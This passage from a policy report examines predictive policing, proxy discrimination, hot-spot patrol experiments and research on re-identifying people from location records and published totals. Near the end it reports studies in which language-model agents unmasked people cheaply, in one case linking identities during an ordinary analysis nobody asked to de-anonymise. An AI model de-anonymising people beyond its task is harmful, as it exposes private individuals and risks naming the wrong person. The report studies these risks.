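Chasalow and colleagues also got comparable results without the official table of surnames. They asked a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, for surnames typical of each group and combined the lists with census figures for areas. The area figures mattered for names such as "Lee". The model listed it as an Asian surname, but most Florida voters called Lee are white or Black, because Asian voters are a small share of the state's electorate. The lists also worked for religious sects in Lebanon's voter register. If a government withheld the table connecting a trait to its proxies, somebody might therefore be able to rebuild it.

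The estimates are still wrong often enough to matter. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026), in *Imputing Race*, compared seven methods on 267,212 small-business loans whose borrowers had stated their race. Every method counted too many White owners and too few Black ones, and some showed a racial gap in lending in the wrong direction. Race is also easier to predict than crime, because American neighbourhoods are often segregated and many surnames are distinctive, whereas future offenders are rare and can't be identified by surname.

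### What makes something a proxy

The town and the loan files both involve proxies, but computer scientists disagree about how to define a proxy. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, sorts the definitions by two main elements. *Capacity* is how accurately someone could infer the forbidden fact from the permitted information. *Use* means that the permitted information helps to produce the decision. A postcode has the capacity to stand in for race wherever neighbourhoods are segregated, even if a bank never looks at it.

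How much a place's score reveals about a person also depends on what else someone knows. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) defines one variable as a proxy for another if, given some set of other facts, knowing the first lets you infer the second. For example, a street's score isn't a proxy for anything about a particular woman until someone learns from a register that she lives there.

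When a place's score reveals nearly everything about a trait of a person linked to it, the score is a *redundant encoding* of that trait. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) uses the term for replacing an explicit test for a protected trait with one that is "in practice, essentially equivalent". Its example is sexual orientation on Facebook. An informal study found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends could predict his own, so deleting the field where he states it hides little. The paper also classes redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there, as a well-known form of redundant encoding.

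They also list a weaker practice, in which a business cuts off a segment of the population where the protected group is merely over-represented. The town's place flag resembles this practice, since offenders are a small minority of the people it covers but ten times as common among them as in the town at large. The three-flag list is nearly always right about the people on it, but it misses seven in eight offenders, so even that list isn't a full redundant encoding.

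Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, define *proxy use* by splitting a program into an intermediate calculation and the rest. The program makes proxy use of a protected fact if the intermediate result is strongly associated with that fact and also influences the final output. They measure influence as the probability that the output changes when one person's intermediate result is replaced with that of another person chosen at random.

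Their examples use a bank that knows applicants' postcodes. If the bank lends only in mostly white postcodes, it is using a proxy for race. If it lends only in a set of postcodes unrelated to race, it is not using a proxy, even though it could have worked out race from the same data. In a more deceptive version, the bank lends in white postcodes and also offers loans to people elsewhere who have shown little interest in borrowing. Approvals then no longer correlate with race, but the proxy is still in the program, and finding it requires access to the code.

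Any map that flags areas where offenders are over-represented can sort residents to some degree, so a rule against having that capacity would forbid many ordinary crime maps. The definition of proxy use from Datta and colleagues avoids this by also requiring that the score be used. Under that definition, a program that picks residents for home visits by their street's score engages in proxy use if the score is closely enough associated with offending. A program that only tells a commander which streets to patrol does not, because it makes no decision about a resident.

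How close is close enough depends on the measure. Datta and colleagues want each variable to predict the other, and they score the strength of a proxy as

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] ÷ *H*(*X*, *Z*)

Here *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty about *X* left once *Z* is known, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the uncertainty about both together. The score is 0 for unrelated variables and 1 if each determines the other. The town's place flag scores about 0.03. The three-flag list scores only about 0.09, although 93% of the people on it will offend, because being off the list reveals so little about whether someone will offend.

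They found the same effect in records of a disputed promotion exam for firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. Passing the lieutenants' exam perfectly predicted that a candidate was not from a minority, but failing it predicted little, and the association was no more than 0.06. A regulator worried about short, accurate lists would do better with Nirek Sharma's test, which uses only the most revealing value of a variable. His illustrative threshold is a Bayes factor of 19. The town's place, route and company flags, at 11 each, would all fall below it, but any two combined would reach 121 if they were independent.

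Checking permitted scores one at a time can therefore miss the reconstruction. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, warn that developers may not know about links that arise only when several features are combined. Datta and colleagues built software to find proxy use that can catch some combinations, but it misses cases where many weak proxies in different parts of a program add up to a strong one. They also assume that the operator hands over the code and isn't trying to evade detection.

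In a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) accept that no method can guarantee that an organisation with strong background knowledge won't infer a protected fact. They ask that its systems "simulate ignorance" by not acting on the fact or its proxies, even where they could. A police force with a crime map and an electoral roll has that kind of background knowledge.

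## Do police sent to a predicted place end up targeting particular people?

Police sent to a predicted place sometimes target particular people, depending mainly on what their commanders ask them to do there. A street's score contains no names, but a police force can look up suspects who live or offend nearby and send officers to watch them. It can also tell officers simply to walk around and be seen. In randomised experiments, each approach has reduced crime in at least one city.

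These experiments provide much better evidence about crime than about how police treat people. Police forces already record burglaries and assaults, so researchers can easily compare crime in places with and without extra patrols. Far fewer researchers have looked at whom the officers stopped.

### Choosing names in Philadelphia

In the summer of 2010, Philadelphia police began testing three tactics in small areas with a lot of violent crime. Local commanders used a map of the previous year's violence to mark out 81 hot spots (Groff, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2015, *Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?*). The average hot spot had 3 miles of streets and covered the area of 22 American football fields. At the city's average population density, about 460 people would live in an area that size.

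For each tactic, commanders picked 27 areas they thought suited it. The researchers randomly chose 20 to receive the tactic, and the other seven got ordinary policing as controls.

Under *foot patrol*, officers walked the area for at least eight hours a day, five days a week, for 12 weeks, nearly always in pairs. Under *problem-oriented policing*, a team studied the causes of an area's crime and tried to fix them, sometimes with help from other public agencies. Under *offender-focused policing*, a dedicated team gave extra attention to named individuals.

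The police used the crime map to choose the hot spots, and the team and an intelligence analyst used police records to draw up the list of names. To qualify, a person needed a history of violent offences, and police intelligence had to suggest that they were still involved in crime. They also had to live in the hot spot or be suspected of violent crimes there. A man with a violent record could therefore be on the list because of his address, even if nobody suspected him of the violence in his area. Someone with the same record who lived and offended outside the hot spots would not have been on it.

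The officers on these teams didn't have to answer radio calls. Most often they kept the listed people under surveillance, but they also made small talk with them, questioned them and served arrest warrants. Some districts showed the photographs on television screens in the rooms where officers meet before a shift, so that everyone on duty would recognize the people listed.

The offender-focused areas did best. This table gives the estimated difference in crime between each tactic's treated areas and its controls, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

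| Tactic | All violent crime | Violent felonies |
|---|---|---|
| Offender-focused policing | −42% (−59% to −19%) | −50% (−67% to −23%) |
| Foot patrol | −5% (−29% to +28%) | +15% (−22% to +68%) |
| Problem-oriented policing | +16% (−18% to +63%) | +20% (−22% to +85%) |

Only the offender-focused results are statistically significant, but the true effect is probably smaller than 42%. The researchers estimated that their design may have had only a 23% chance of detecting a 30% fall in violent crime from this tactic. When a test this weak produces a significant result, chance has often exaggerated the effect. Groff and colleagues argue instead that a significant result from a weak test must reflect a large effect.

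The experiment is also a poor guide to whether lists work better than the alternatives. The problem-oriented teams had to fit the work in between radio calls, and in almost half of their areas they focused on something other than violence, such as property crime. The foot patrols turned up as planned, but eight of the 20 worked only day shifts and missed the busier evenings.

Some officers assigned only to a place still looked for particular people. In interviews, officers from four of the foot patrols mentioned focusing on "problem people". At four of the problem-oriented sites, the police looked for known offenders.

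Article 5(1)(d) would probably allow a European police force to do what Philadelphia did. Analysts seem to have compiled the lists themselves, so there may have been no AI system for the ban to cover. Even if software had ranked the names, the ban would probably not have applied, because the lists were based partly on records of violence, and the European Commission regards a past conviction as the kind of verifiable fact that takes a prediction outside the ban. Intelligence about someone's way of life is harder to verify, but the lists were only partly based on it.

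### What a list means for everyone else

Fitzpatrick and colleagues advise police to predict where crime will happen, not who will commit it. Groff and colleagues come close to arguing the opposite. They think officers who enter a hot spot without a short list of names are more likely to take action against law-abiding people, whereas officers with a list can leave most residents alone.

In support, the researchers mention another analysis that found no significant difference in pedestrian stops, car stops or narcotics incidents, but they don't give its figures. If the number of stops stayed the same while officers paid more attention to the people on the list, officers may well have stopped other residents less often. The total can't show this, because it counts ten stops of one man the same as one stop each of ten people. With only seven control areas, the researchers could also have missed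 a moderate increase.

The same research group surveyed residents by post before and after the experiment. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of evaluated crime programmes, residents of the offender-focused areas felt no safer afterwards and viewed the police no better or worse. Only about 9% of households replied, probably not the same ones each time. The survey went to ordinary homes in the area, so it does not show how the listed people experienced the extra attention.

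There is a little evidence about the effects of such attention. Groff and colleagues cite evaluations of two older programmes, in Washington and Phoenix, where special units pursued repeat offenders across the whole city. The people these units targeted were more likely to be arrested, and received longer prison sentences, than offenders the police handled as usual. A supporter of lists would count that as success, but it also shows how much depends on listing the right people. Groff and colleagues do not estimate how many people on Philadelphia's lists had stopped offending.

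### How Dutch officers added suspects to a crime map

Philadelphia's police commanders asked for names from the start. The Dutch police introduced a system that predicted only places, but people who later handled the predictions added names.

The Crime Anticipation System divides the Netherlands into squares 125 metres on a side and estimates the risk of crime in each for four-hour blocks. The Dutch police introduced it in one district in 2013 and were using it across the country by 2018. In *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (2018), Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman studied how police in one large city used it. One of the researchers spent 410 hours observing the work, including 90 briefings, and the team held 18 formal interviews.

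The police assigned *intelligence officers*, back-office staff who knew the police databases well, to explain the predictions. The maps they received were hard to use. Hot spots sometimes covered whole districts, and the system once predicted thefts from cars in places where cars weren't allowed. The intelligence officers couldn't see which variables had produced a given prediction.

The system's lead developer wanted them to add context, for example that the houses in an area had poor locks. A police commander wanted more specific information. He told the researchers that officers soon lose interest in broad goals, but "If you dare to add possible suspects, then they will quickly start searching".

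The intelligence officers searched other police databases for suspects and added them to the single slide that patrol officers saw at their briefing. At one briefing in June 2018, the system had predicted a high level of nuisance, and an intelligence officer had added by hand a suspect she could connect with it. Several patrol officers objected because they knew him as a much "tougher guy" and thought it ridiculous to watch him merely for nuisance. The commander answered that there would surely be a reasonable link, since the information came from the intelligence department, and the officers dropped their objection.

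The intelligence officers did look up individuals, at least in this city. Waardenburg and colleagues describe adding suspects as part of these officers' work, and one said he might advise his colleagues to focus on a particular person. The study doesn't report how often the officers looked up individuals or whether anyone later stopped the man on the slide.

The prediction was very weak evidence against the man, because a forecast of nuisance in a neighbourhood fits a great many people. The police database narrowed them down to one. The forecast gave an intelligence officer a reason to search for somebody. It also gave the officer's guess more authority, because the guess appeared on the same slide as the computer's prediction. Waardenburg and colleagues think the slides made the added information look like part of the system's output. Patrol officers already tended to trust that output over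 their own judgement, and one of them, impressed by the number of variables, called the system a "monster".

The system also used some information about people to score places. Its roughly 50 variables included family income, the number of suspects living in an area and the distance to the nearest known burglar. A square could therefore score higher because a burglar lived nearby. An intelligence officer who then searched for suspects near that square might find the same burglar and treat the prediction as new evidence against him, even though his own record had helped produce it. Waardenburg and colleagues don't report a case like this, but nothing in the procedure they describe would have prevented one.

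People used their judgement in choosing the places as well. On one shift, two intelligence officers had to choose between two squares that kept coming up and two that had never come up before. They chose the new ones because they thought patrol officers would get bored with the old ones.

*In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022), which covers 31 months of fieldwork, reports that the intelligence officers relied on the system less over time. They couldn't work out how it reached its predictions, so they eventually replaced them with their own judgements.

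All of this happened before the AI Act existed, but the ban would probably not cover it today, because the software scored squares and a human picked the suspect. That could change if the police used software to list likely suspects for each high-scoring square. The software would then be assessing individuals, and the police would need facts about actual offences to stay outside the ban.

### Patrols that named nobody

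Fitzpatrick and colleagues' trial in Pittsburgh is the best evidence that police can act on a forecast without singling people out. Each week they selected 36 squares, 500 feet on a side, where they expected serious violence. The squares covered 0.5% of the city.

To measure the effect, the researchers split each of the city's six police zones in half. Police received the predicted squares for one half of a zone one week and for the other half the next. The researchers withheld the remaining predictions and used those squares as controls. In this *crossover* design, the same areas alternate between treated and untreated, so lasting differences between them mostly cancel out.

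Officers visited the squares between calls. A square received about 13 patrols in its week on the list, totaling 35.5 minutes a day. Over the year, the treated squares had 24 fewer homicides, rapes, robberies and aggravated assaults than the controls, a reduction of 25.3%. The number of Black and other non-white victims fell by 25, or 39.7%, so place-based policing also benefited some of the people critics expect it to harm. Foot patrols accounted for the effect, and car patrols did not measurably reduce violence.

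Pittsburgh's policy was for officers on these patrols to talk to residents and avoid cracking down on minor offences. Police analysts counted four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each one. Two were for minor drug offences, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Fitzpatrick and colleagues conclude that the programme did not lead to excessive arrests of minorities.

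Four arrests are too few to compare ethnic groups, or for arrests to have seriously burdened any group. More importantly, the count excludes stops, searches and questioning, which are much more common than arrests. The patrols were also short, and because the halves of each zone alternated, no square was on the list two weeks in a row. A permanent programme could send officers to the same corner every week, and Fitzpatrick and colleagues say that larger programmes need their own studies.

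Patrols in the trial also prevented fewer violent crimes where they were spread over more of the city. Half of the squares were *chronic* hot spots, where violence had been high for a year, and half were *temporary* ones, where the researchers' model predicted a flare-up. Over the year the temporary squares covered 9% of the city and the chronic ones only 1.8%, so patrols in the temporary squares reached more residents, but reached each of them less often. Patrols prevented about 19 violent crimes in the chronic squares and five in the temporary ones.

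In another test, *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) used commercial software called HunchLab to forecast crime in squares of equal size. The software used data about areas, such as past crime, bus stops, rents and household income. The researchers randomly divided 20 police districts into four groups. In one group, officers were only told about the predicted squares at the start of their shift. In two others, the police also assigned a car to the squares for eight hours a day. One of these groups used marked cars with uniformed officers, and the other used unmarked cars with plain-clothes officers. The fourth group carried on as usual.

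The marked cars were meant to deter criminals by being seen, while the unmarked cars were meant to let officers watch people unnoticed and catch them in the act. Only the marked cars showed a clear benefit, with property crime 31% lower than expected during the patrols and 40% lower in the eight hours afterwards.

That is encouraging for anyone who wants patrols to deter crime without singling people out, but the squares were so small, and had so little crime, that the experiment lacked statistical power. Cars didn't help in Pittsburgh, but the two results may be compatible, because researchers there measured violence and expected a car patrol to last about five minutes, while a Philadelphia car spent the whole shift on its squares.

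### Does preventing crime require stopping people?

The evidence is mixed on whether police can reduce crime without stopping and searching people. If they can't, police sent to a predicted place would nearly always end up singling someone out.

Two foot patrol experiments in Philadelphia show how much the number of stops can vary. In the earlier one, which Groff and colleagues use as a comparison, new recruits patrolled violent hot spots. Pedestrian stops rose by 64% and vehicle stops by 7%, and violent crime fell by 23%. In the 2010 experiment, many of the officers were veterans, and there was no significant increase in police activity or fall in violence. The stops may explain the different results for violence, but the recruits also spent twice as long in their areas each day, and those areas were smaller. Police chose places rather than people in both experiments, so that choice can't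 explain why one produced so many more stops.

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed this kind of research for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews of social programmes. It found 65 studies containing 78 tests, 62 of which reported a noteworthy reduction in crime or disorder. The average effect was small, and it was smaller in the randomised experiments, though still statistically significant. Nearby streets were more likely to share the benefit than to receive displaced crime.

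A few of the listed programmes relied heavily on enforcement. In Newark, New Jersey, police sent large numbers of officers to one area to act against street disorder and drug dealing, and violence fell by 30% compared with a control zone. In Kansas City, police seized 65% more guns in a target area, and gun crime there fell by 49%. Police usually find guns by searching people, cars or homes, so the seizures must have involved many individuals. Residents who answered a survey generally supported the approach, so not everyone in high-crime areas sees intensive policing as harmful.

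An experiment in St. Louis tried to separate the effect of police presence from that of enforcement. Eight hot spots for gun violence got extra patrols whose officers also took enforcement action on their own initiative, eight got extra patrols without such enforcement, and 16 were controls. Gun assaults fell significantly only in the areas with the added enforcement. But Braga and colleagues note that policing in the areas with plain patrols differed little from policing in the control areas, so the experiment barely tested whether presence alone is enough.

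The evidence on the other side includes the Pittsburgh trial itself and a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, cited by Fitzpatrick and colleagues. In the meta-analysis, community-oriented policing and problem-solving at hot spots had larger effects than enforcement. On balance, police don't appear to need many stops to prevent crime at a hot spot, though a force that wants to make them can cite studies in which they seemed to help.

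Patrols can also affect residents without any rise in stops or arrests. In St. Louis County, outside the city, researchers randomly assigned 71 residential hot spots to extra patrols, problem-oriented policing or the usual policing. Calls to the police fell by 5% with extra patrols and 7% with problem-oriented policing. In the short term, residents of the areas with extra patrols came to trust the police less than residents of the areas with the usual policing, and thought the police treated people less fairly. Residents of the areas with problem-oriented policing did not. Later, residents of both kinds of area were more willing to cooperate with the police, so the loss of trust may not have lasted or may not have mattered much.

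### When a place becomes a list

A forecast for a place becomes a list of people when somebody looks up who is connected with the place. Offender-focused policing requires that step, and Philadelphia's 2010 experiment is not the only example of such policing. Braga and colleagues list a trial in Port St. Lucie, Florida, where detectives contacted repeat offenders in 24 hot spots, and another Philadelphia programme that monitored and prosecuted repeat offenders in areas with a lot of gun crime.

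In Los Angeles, Operation LASER combined a strategy for places with one for people. The police identified five corridors with a lot of gun violence and set out to remove repeat offenders and gang members from them. An evaluation compared 20 small reporting districts that received both strategies with 314 control districts. Monthly gun crime fell by 5% for the programme as a whole, and gun crime fell by 7% in the districts that received both strategies. The evaluators didn't assign the districts at random, so other differences between them might explain some of the fall. They recorded only crime, so the evaluation doesn't show how police treated the people they set out to remove.

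Police can take the same step faster with number plates. A plate reader is a camera that reads the plates of passing cars and checks them against a list, such as one of stolen vehicles. In Mesa, Arizona, researchers identified 117 routes with a lot of car theft and assigned 45 of them to patrols with plate readers and 45 to patrols that checked plates by hand. Police in Buffalo, New York, used the readers at roadblocks in 46 high-crime locations. Patrols in both cities were sent to chosen places, but each check was of a single car. Drivers whose plates matched nothing on the list could drive on, so who was singled out depended on what the police had put on the list.

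Some programmes target groups of people within a place without naming individuals. In Jersey City, New Jersey, police working in hot spots targeted people in the sex and drug trades, but Groff and colleagues note that the police had no specific list of offenders. Officers therefore had to decide on the street who belonged to either trade. Prostitution fell by 45% at one target site and drug crime by 58% at another.

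New York's Operation Impact gave officers even more discretion over whom to approach. For nine years the city's police sent extra officers to high-crime areas with orders to enforce the law proactively. Local commanders and crime analysts chose the areas from their own knowledge of where crime happened. The programme needed no forecasting software or list of suspects, so a ban on predictions about people or places would not have changed its basic method.

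By contrast, officers patrolling on foot or in marked cars don't have to look up anyone's name. They may still do so, as some did in Philadelphia, unless their orders or managers discourage it.

### What the researchers didn't count

The most direct evidence on arrests and ethnicity comes from Los Angeles. According to Fitzpatrick and colleagues, Brantingham and colleagues compared areas there that police patrolled based on forecasts with control areas, and found no significant difference between them in arrest rates by racial and ethnic group.

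This counts against the claim that forecasts make arrests more discriminatory, but it doesn't show that the arrests were fair to begin with. Suppose 60% of the people arrested in both sets of areas belonged to one minority. The comparison would find no difference, whether that share reflected who had committed crimes or whom officers preferred to stop. The comparison also leaves out people whom police stopped but didn't arrest.

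Most hot-spot research doesn't go even that far. Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and recorded no outcome except crime and its displacement for more than half of them. That slightly overstates the problem, because researchers sometimes publish other results separately, as they did with the residents' survey in Philadelphia. The other outcomes in the review are typically surveys of residents or counts of visible disorder, which don't show whether police kept stopping the same few people.

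A trial could test whether officers sent to predicted places target particular people by comparing how many different people they stopped in treated and control areas, how many they stopped repeatedly, and how many of the stops uncovered an offence. Breaking those figures down by ethnic group would test Monroy's guess that officers sent to a forecast burglary single out people who look out of place. For programmes that keep lists of people, researchers would also need to know how many of those people went on to offend, and whether anyone was ever taken off the list.

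In Philadelphia, the offender-focused teams filed reports that named the people they were targeting and recorded how many times officers had questioned each of them. Groff and colleagues used the reports to check that the teams were carrying out the tactic as planned, and measured its results by the number of crimes.

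## How easily can individuals be recovered from location records and published totals?

The officers in Philadelphia and the Netherlands found suspects in police files that already contained names, but many other data sets don't include them. A phone company can replace each customer's name with a random number before selling records of where phones have been, and a statistics office can publish only totals for an area. *Re-identification* means finding out who an unnamed record is about. Anyone who wants to turn a score for a place or route into a judgement about a person must first find out who was there, which may require re-identification.

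Detailed location records are easy to re-identify. Totals are safer, but an *aggregation attack* can still recover facts about individuals by combining totals, averages or other group figures. These attacks work best when there are many exact figures about small groups.

### Singling out a phone

In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied the mobile phone records of 1.5 million people. Knowing four random points from a person's record, each a place and a time, was enough to single out that record for 95% of people.

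An *anonymity set* is a group of people who cannot be told apart in a data set. For those 95%, four points reduce the anonymity set to one person. The points could come from dated photographs, online check-ins or a neighbour who saw the person.

Making location records coarser does little to protect individuals. De Montjoye and colleagues found that the share of unique traces falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. Making the data ten times coarser therefore multiplies that share by about 0.79, which would reduce it from 95% to about 75%.

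Figures are lower in other places. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, a study of Shenzhen in China, found that four location points singled out nearly 75% of people, and that adding more points hardly raised this above 80%. The study focused on people who phoned often, who made up only 37% of the city's mobile users. People who rarely use a phone leave fewer points to match.

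*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) found that two known points singled out about 70% of people in three months of phone records from a million people. The paper tested a more serious objection, that people look unique only because the data sets are small. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam had estimated that four points would single out just 1% of people in a data set of about 20 million. His method assumes that everyone who isn't unique has exactly one double, which makes uniqueness fall as fast as possible as the data set grows. With two points, 86% of people were unique in a sample of 200,000, and his method predicted 30% for the full million.

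Farzanehfar and colleagues use a statistical model to estimate that four points would single out 93% of people in a country of 60 million. Their mathematical lower bound, which needs fewer assumptions, is 22% for four points and 87% for five. Even 22% is more than four times the 5% risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts.

Publishers of location data can also hide where and when it was recorded. The Japanese data set *YJMob100K* contains the movements of 100,000 phone users in an unnamed city. Its publishers rounded locations to 500-metre squares and times to half-hours, and removed the dates. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports restoring the true dates for all 100,000 users from weekly rhythms, public holidays and sudden crowds at events. The dates don't identify anyone by themselves, but they make it much easier to match a user's movements with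 a dated photograph.

### How identification changes with the size of the crowd

Location is unusual in how well it keeps working as the crowd grows. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, compared it with other methods by the share of people whom each identifies correctly. If four people share the same known details, anyone guessing among them has a 25% chance of being right. Averaged over everyone, the success rate is

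*κ* = (1 ÷ *n*) × the sum, over all *n* people, of 1 ÷ (size of that person's anonymity set)

Each anonymity set adds 1 to that sum, so the rate is the number of sets divided by the number of people. If each block on a crime map holds 230 residents, someone who knows only a person's block would pick the right resident 0.4% of the time.

A method that identifies people in a small group can fail in a large one. If it identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000, Rocher and colleagues' formula forecasts that it will identify only 21% in a group of 10,000. Identifying people by writing style, or by whom their phones contact, becomes much less accurate once there are more than 100 to 1,000 candidates. Face recognition loses far less accuracy as the group grows. Rocher and colleagues forecast that one older Google system would correctly identify 62% of everyone on Earth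 from a single photograph.

The figure for faces is a rough guess because it extrapolates from a million faces to 7.5 billion, a population 7,500 times larger. For machine-learning methods, forecasts were typically off by 10 percentage points for a population ten times larger than the one tested, and by 18 points for one a hundred times larger. Police also rarely need to search the whole world. If they suspect that a burglar lives on a particular street, they have a few hundred candidates, and even a method that loses accuracy in large populations might pick out the right one.

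### From a trace to a name

A unique location trace does not by itself reveal a person's name, and linking the two used to be slow. In 2007 the researcher John Krumm used two weeks of GPS traces from 172 drivers to work out where each of them lived, then looked up the addresses in a free directory. He named about 5% of the drivers.

In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) had AI agents try to identify people from location records. These agents are language models that can plan a task, search the web and act on what they find. The researchers recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace, if they had one, adding invented leisure stops as noise.

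The agents first found where the phone was at night and during working hours. They converted both locations into addresses and looked up the home in the Swiss register of buildings. They could continue the search if the home was a single-family house, but a large block of flats could end it. They then searched directories, company websites and social media for someone who matched both addresses, and tried to confirm the best candidate from other sources.

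The agents named 19 of the 43 people in the sample and were right about 18, or 42% of the total. After searching the web themselves, the researchers judged that only 25 of the 43 could be named, so the agents found 72% of those. Each attempt cost $2.24 on average, or a little over $5 per correct name, and took 17 minutes without supervision. The researchers did not time a human analyst for comparison. Real traces might be noisier than the simulated ones, but they also include visits to clubs, churches and relatives, which could provide more clues.

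### Identifying people from what they write

Language models have also made it cheap to identify people from ordinary text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each person's posts, then gave the rest to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 people, got 25 wrong and mostly abstained on the others. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

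These people had never tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that they were much easier to identify than most users with pseudonyms. Their main argument is that models make identifying people cheaper. The models use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, such as a job, a city and an unusual hobby mentioned months apart. Most people with pseudonyms were safe because nobody would pay an investigator to spend hours on them, but using a model costs only a few dollars, which is a much weaker deterrent.

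The number of candidates also matters less for this method than for matching by writing style. In a separate test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts, setting the method so that 90% of its answers were right. It found 68% of the matches among 1,000 candidates and 55% among 89,000. This probably doesn't contradict Rocher and colleagues' findings, because the newer method relies mainly on what people say and much less on their writing style.

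The models also need less expert preparation. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier attack on film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Given two slightly inaccurate ratings, an agent running GPT-5 found the right person among 1,000 users 79% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for the original hand-built method and 53% for an agent running Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time, so GPT-5 improved on the original method only when there was very little information.

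Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 old search histories, chosen because the users kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests. It identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm. In another experiment, they asked for an ordinary analysis of two data sets without requesting anybody's identity, and Claude 4.5 still linked the right person in 16 of 20 cases. A rule that covers only systems intended to identify people might not apply to such an analysis.

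Removing names from text gives little protection. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, generated 822 interviews based on real people who had publicly introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best setups each identified the person in 47 to 48% of the interviews, taking between 41 seconds and about four minutes per interview on average. Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 of the interviews in which at least one model had identified the person. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model still identified the person in 85% of these interviews. A job description, a project and a period of years were often enough to identify someone.

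Telling the models to respect privacy worked better, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's searches still turned up the person's name in 62% of the interviews, even though it named nobody in its answers. A provider could log or block such searches, but several of the strongest models in the study have downloadable weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them without a provider. Three of these models identified 15 to 28% of the people without any web search, using what they had learned in training.

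The people in this test all had a public presence, so the percentages are weak evidence about someone who has never appeared online. Mistakes can hurt such people too. When the right name was among the search results but the model chose another answer, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. Police who acted on that answer would be targeting someone with no connection to the record.

### Subtracting one total from another

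Published totals can reveal what happened at a single home, even though they contain no individual location traces to match. Suppose a police website lets visitors draw any area on a map and see how many domestic violence calls came from it last year. If a visitor draws an area containing 40 homes and gets a total of seven, then redraws it without the corner house and gets five, they know that two calls came from the corner house.

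Subtracting the total for 39 homes from the total for the same 39 homes plus one more reveals the figure for the extra home. This is called *differencing*. The usual precaution of withholding totals for very small groups doesn't prevent it, because neither group is very small. Differencing can also work over time, without any map tool, if a total changes in the month when a single family moves in.

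### Solving for everyone at once

*Reconstruction* extends the same idea by treating every published figure as an equation. Suppose a statistics office publishes these facts about a block with three residents:

- The mean age of all three is 40.
- The median age is 36.
- Two residents are women, and their mean age is 30.

The three ages must add up to 120 and the women's ages to 60, so the man is 60. The median of three ages is the middle one, so one of the women must be 36. The other woman is then 24, and no other set of ages fits.

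None of these figures reveals all three ages on its own. The overall mean and median together leave 37 possible sets of whole-number ages, from 0, 36 and 84 to 36, 36 and 48. Adding the women's mean leaves only one. An official who checked each figure separately could reasonably approve all of them.

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that this is a general problem. They imagined a database with a yes-or-no fact about each of *n* people, and an attacker who can ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". Even if every answer is wrong, the attacker can recover nearly the whole database with a manageable number of questions, as long as the errors are much smaller than the square root of *n*. For 10,000 people the square root is 100, so answers that are off by two or three would protect almost nobody.

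The proof assumes that the attacker can ask about a great many overlapping groups. A burglary map with one score per street does not come close to allowing this. A police force would come much closer if it also published separate tables of suspects' ages, sexes and nationalities for each street.

### Recovering paths from crowd counts

Phone companies often publish only how many people were near each mast at each time. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash* (2017), Xu and colleagues recovered individuals' paths from such counts without knowing anything about them beforehand.

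The method relies on people's habits. Most people stay in one place at night, so the night-time counts are easy to split into individuals. During the day, the method matches people at one moment to places at the next, giving priority to the most plausible movements. It then joins paths from one day to the next by matching similar routines.

On two real data sets, covering tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of people, the recovered paths were about 73 to 91% accurate. Some of that accuracy may come from easy guesses, such as that a sleeping person hasn't moved. The paths carry no names, but four known points can single out this kind of unnamed trace, so someone could combine the two attacks.

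In a *membership inference* attack, the attacker tries only to find out whether a particular person is among those counted. Apostolos Pyrgelis, Carmela Troncoso and Emiliano De Cristofaro tested one in 2017 on counts of London public transport passengers and San Francisco taxis. An attacker who knows something about the target's usual movements trains a classifier on totals with and without that person, then applies it to the real totals. The attack tends to work better when the totals cover fewer people.

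Learning that someone is included in a count of all London passengers reveals almost nothing, but if the count covers phones at a protest or visitors to an addiction clinic, their inclusion reveals what they might want to hide.

### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The largest demonstration of reconstruction used the 2010 US census, from which the Census Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to rebuild a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of 308.7 million people. The team included many current and former Bureau staff.

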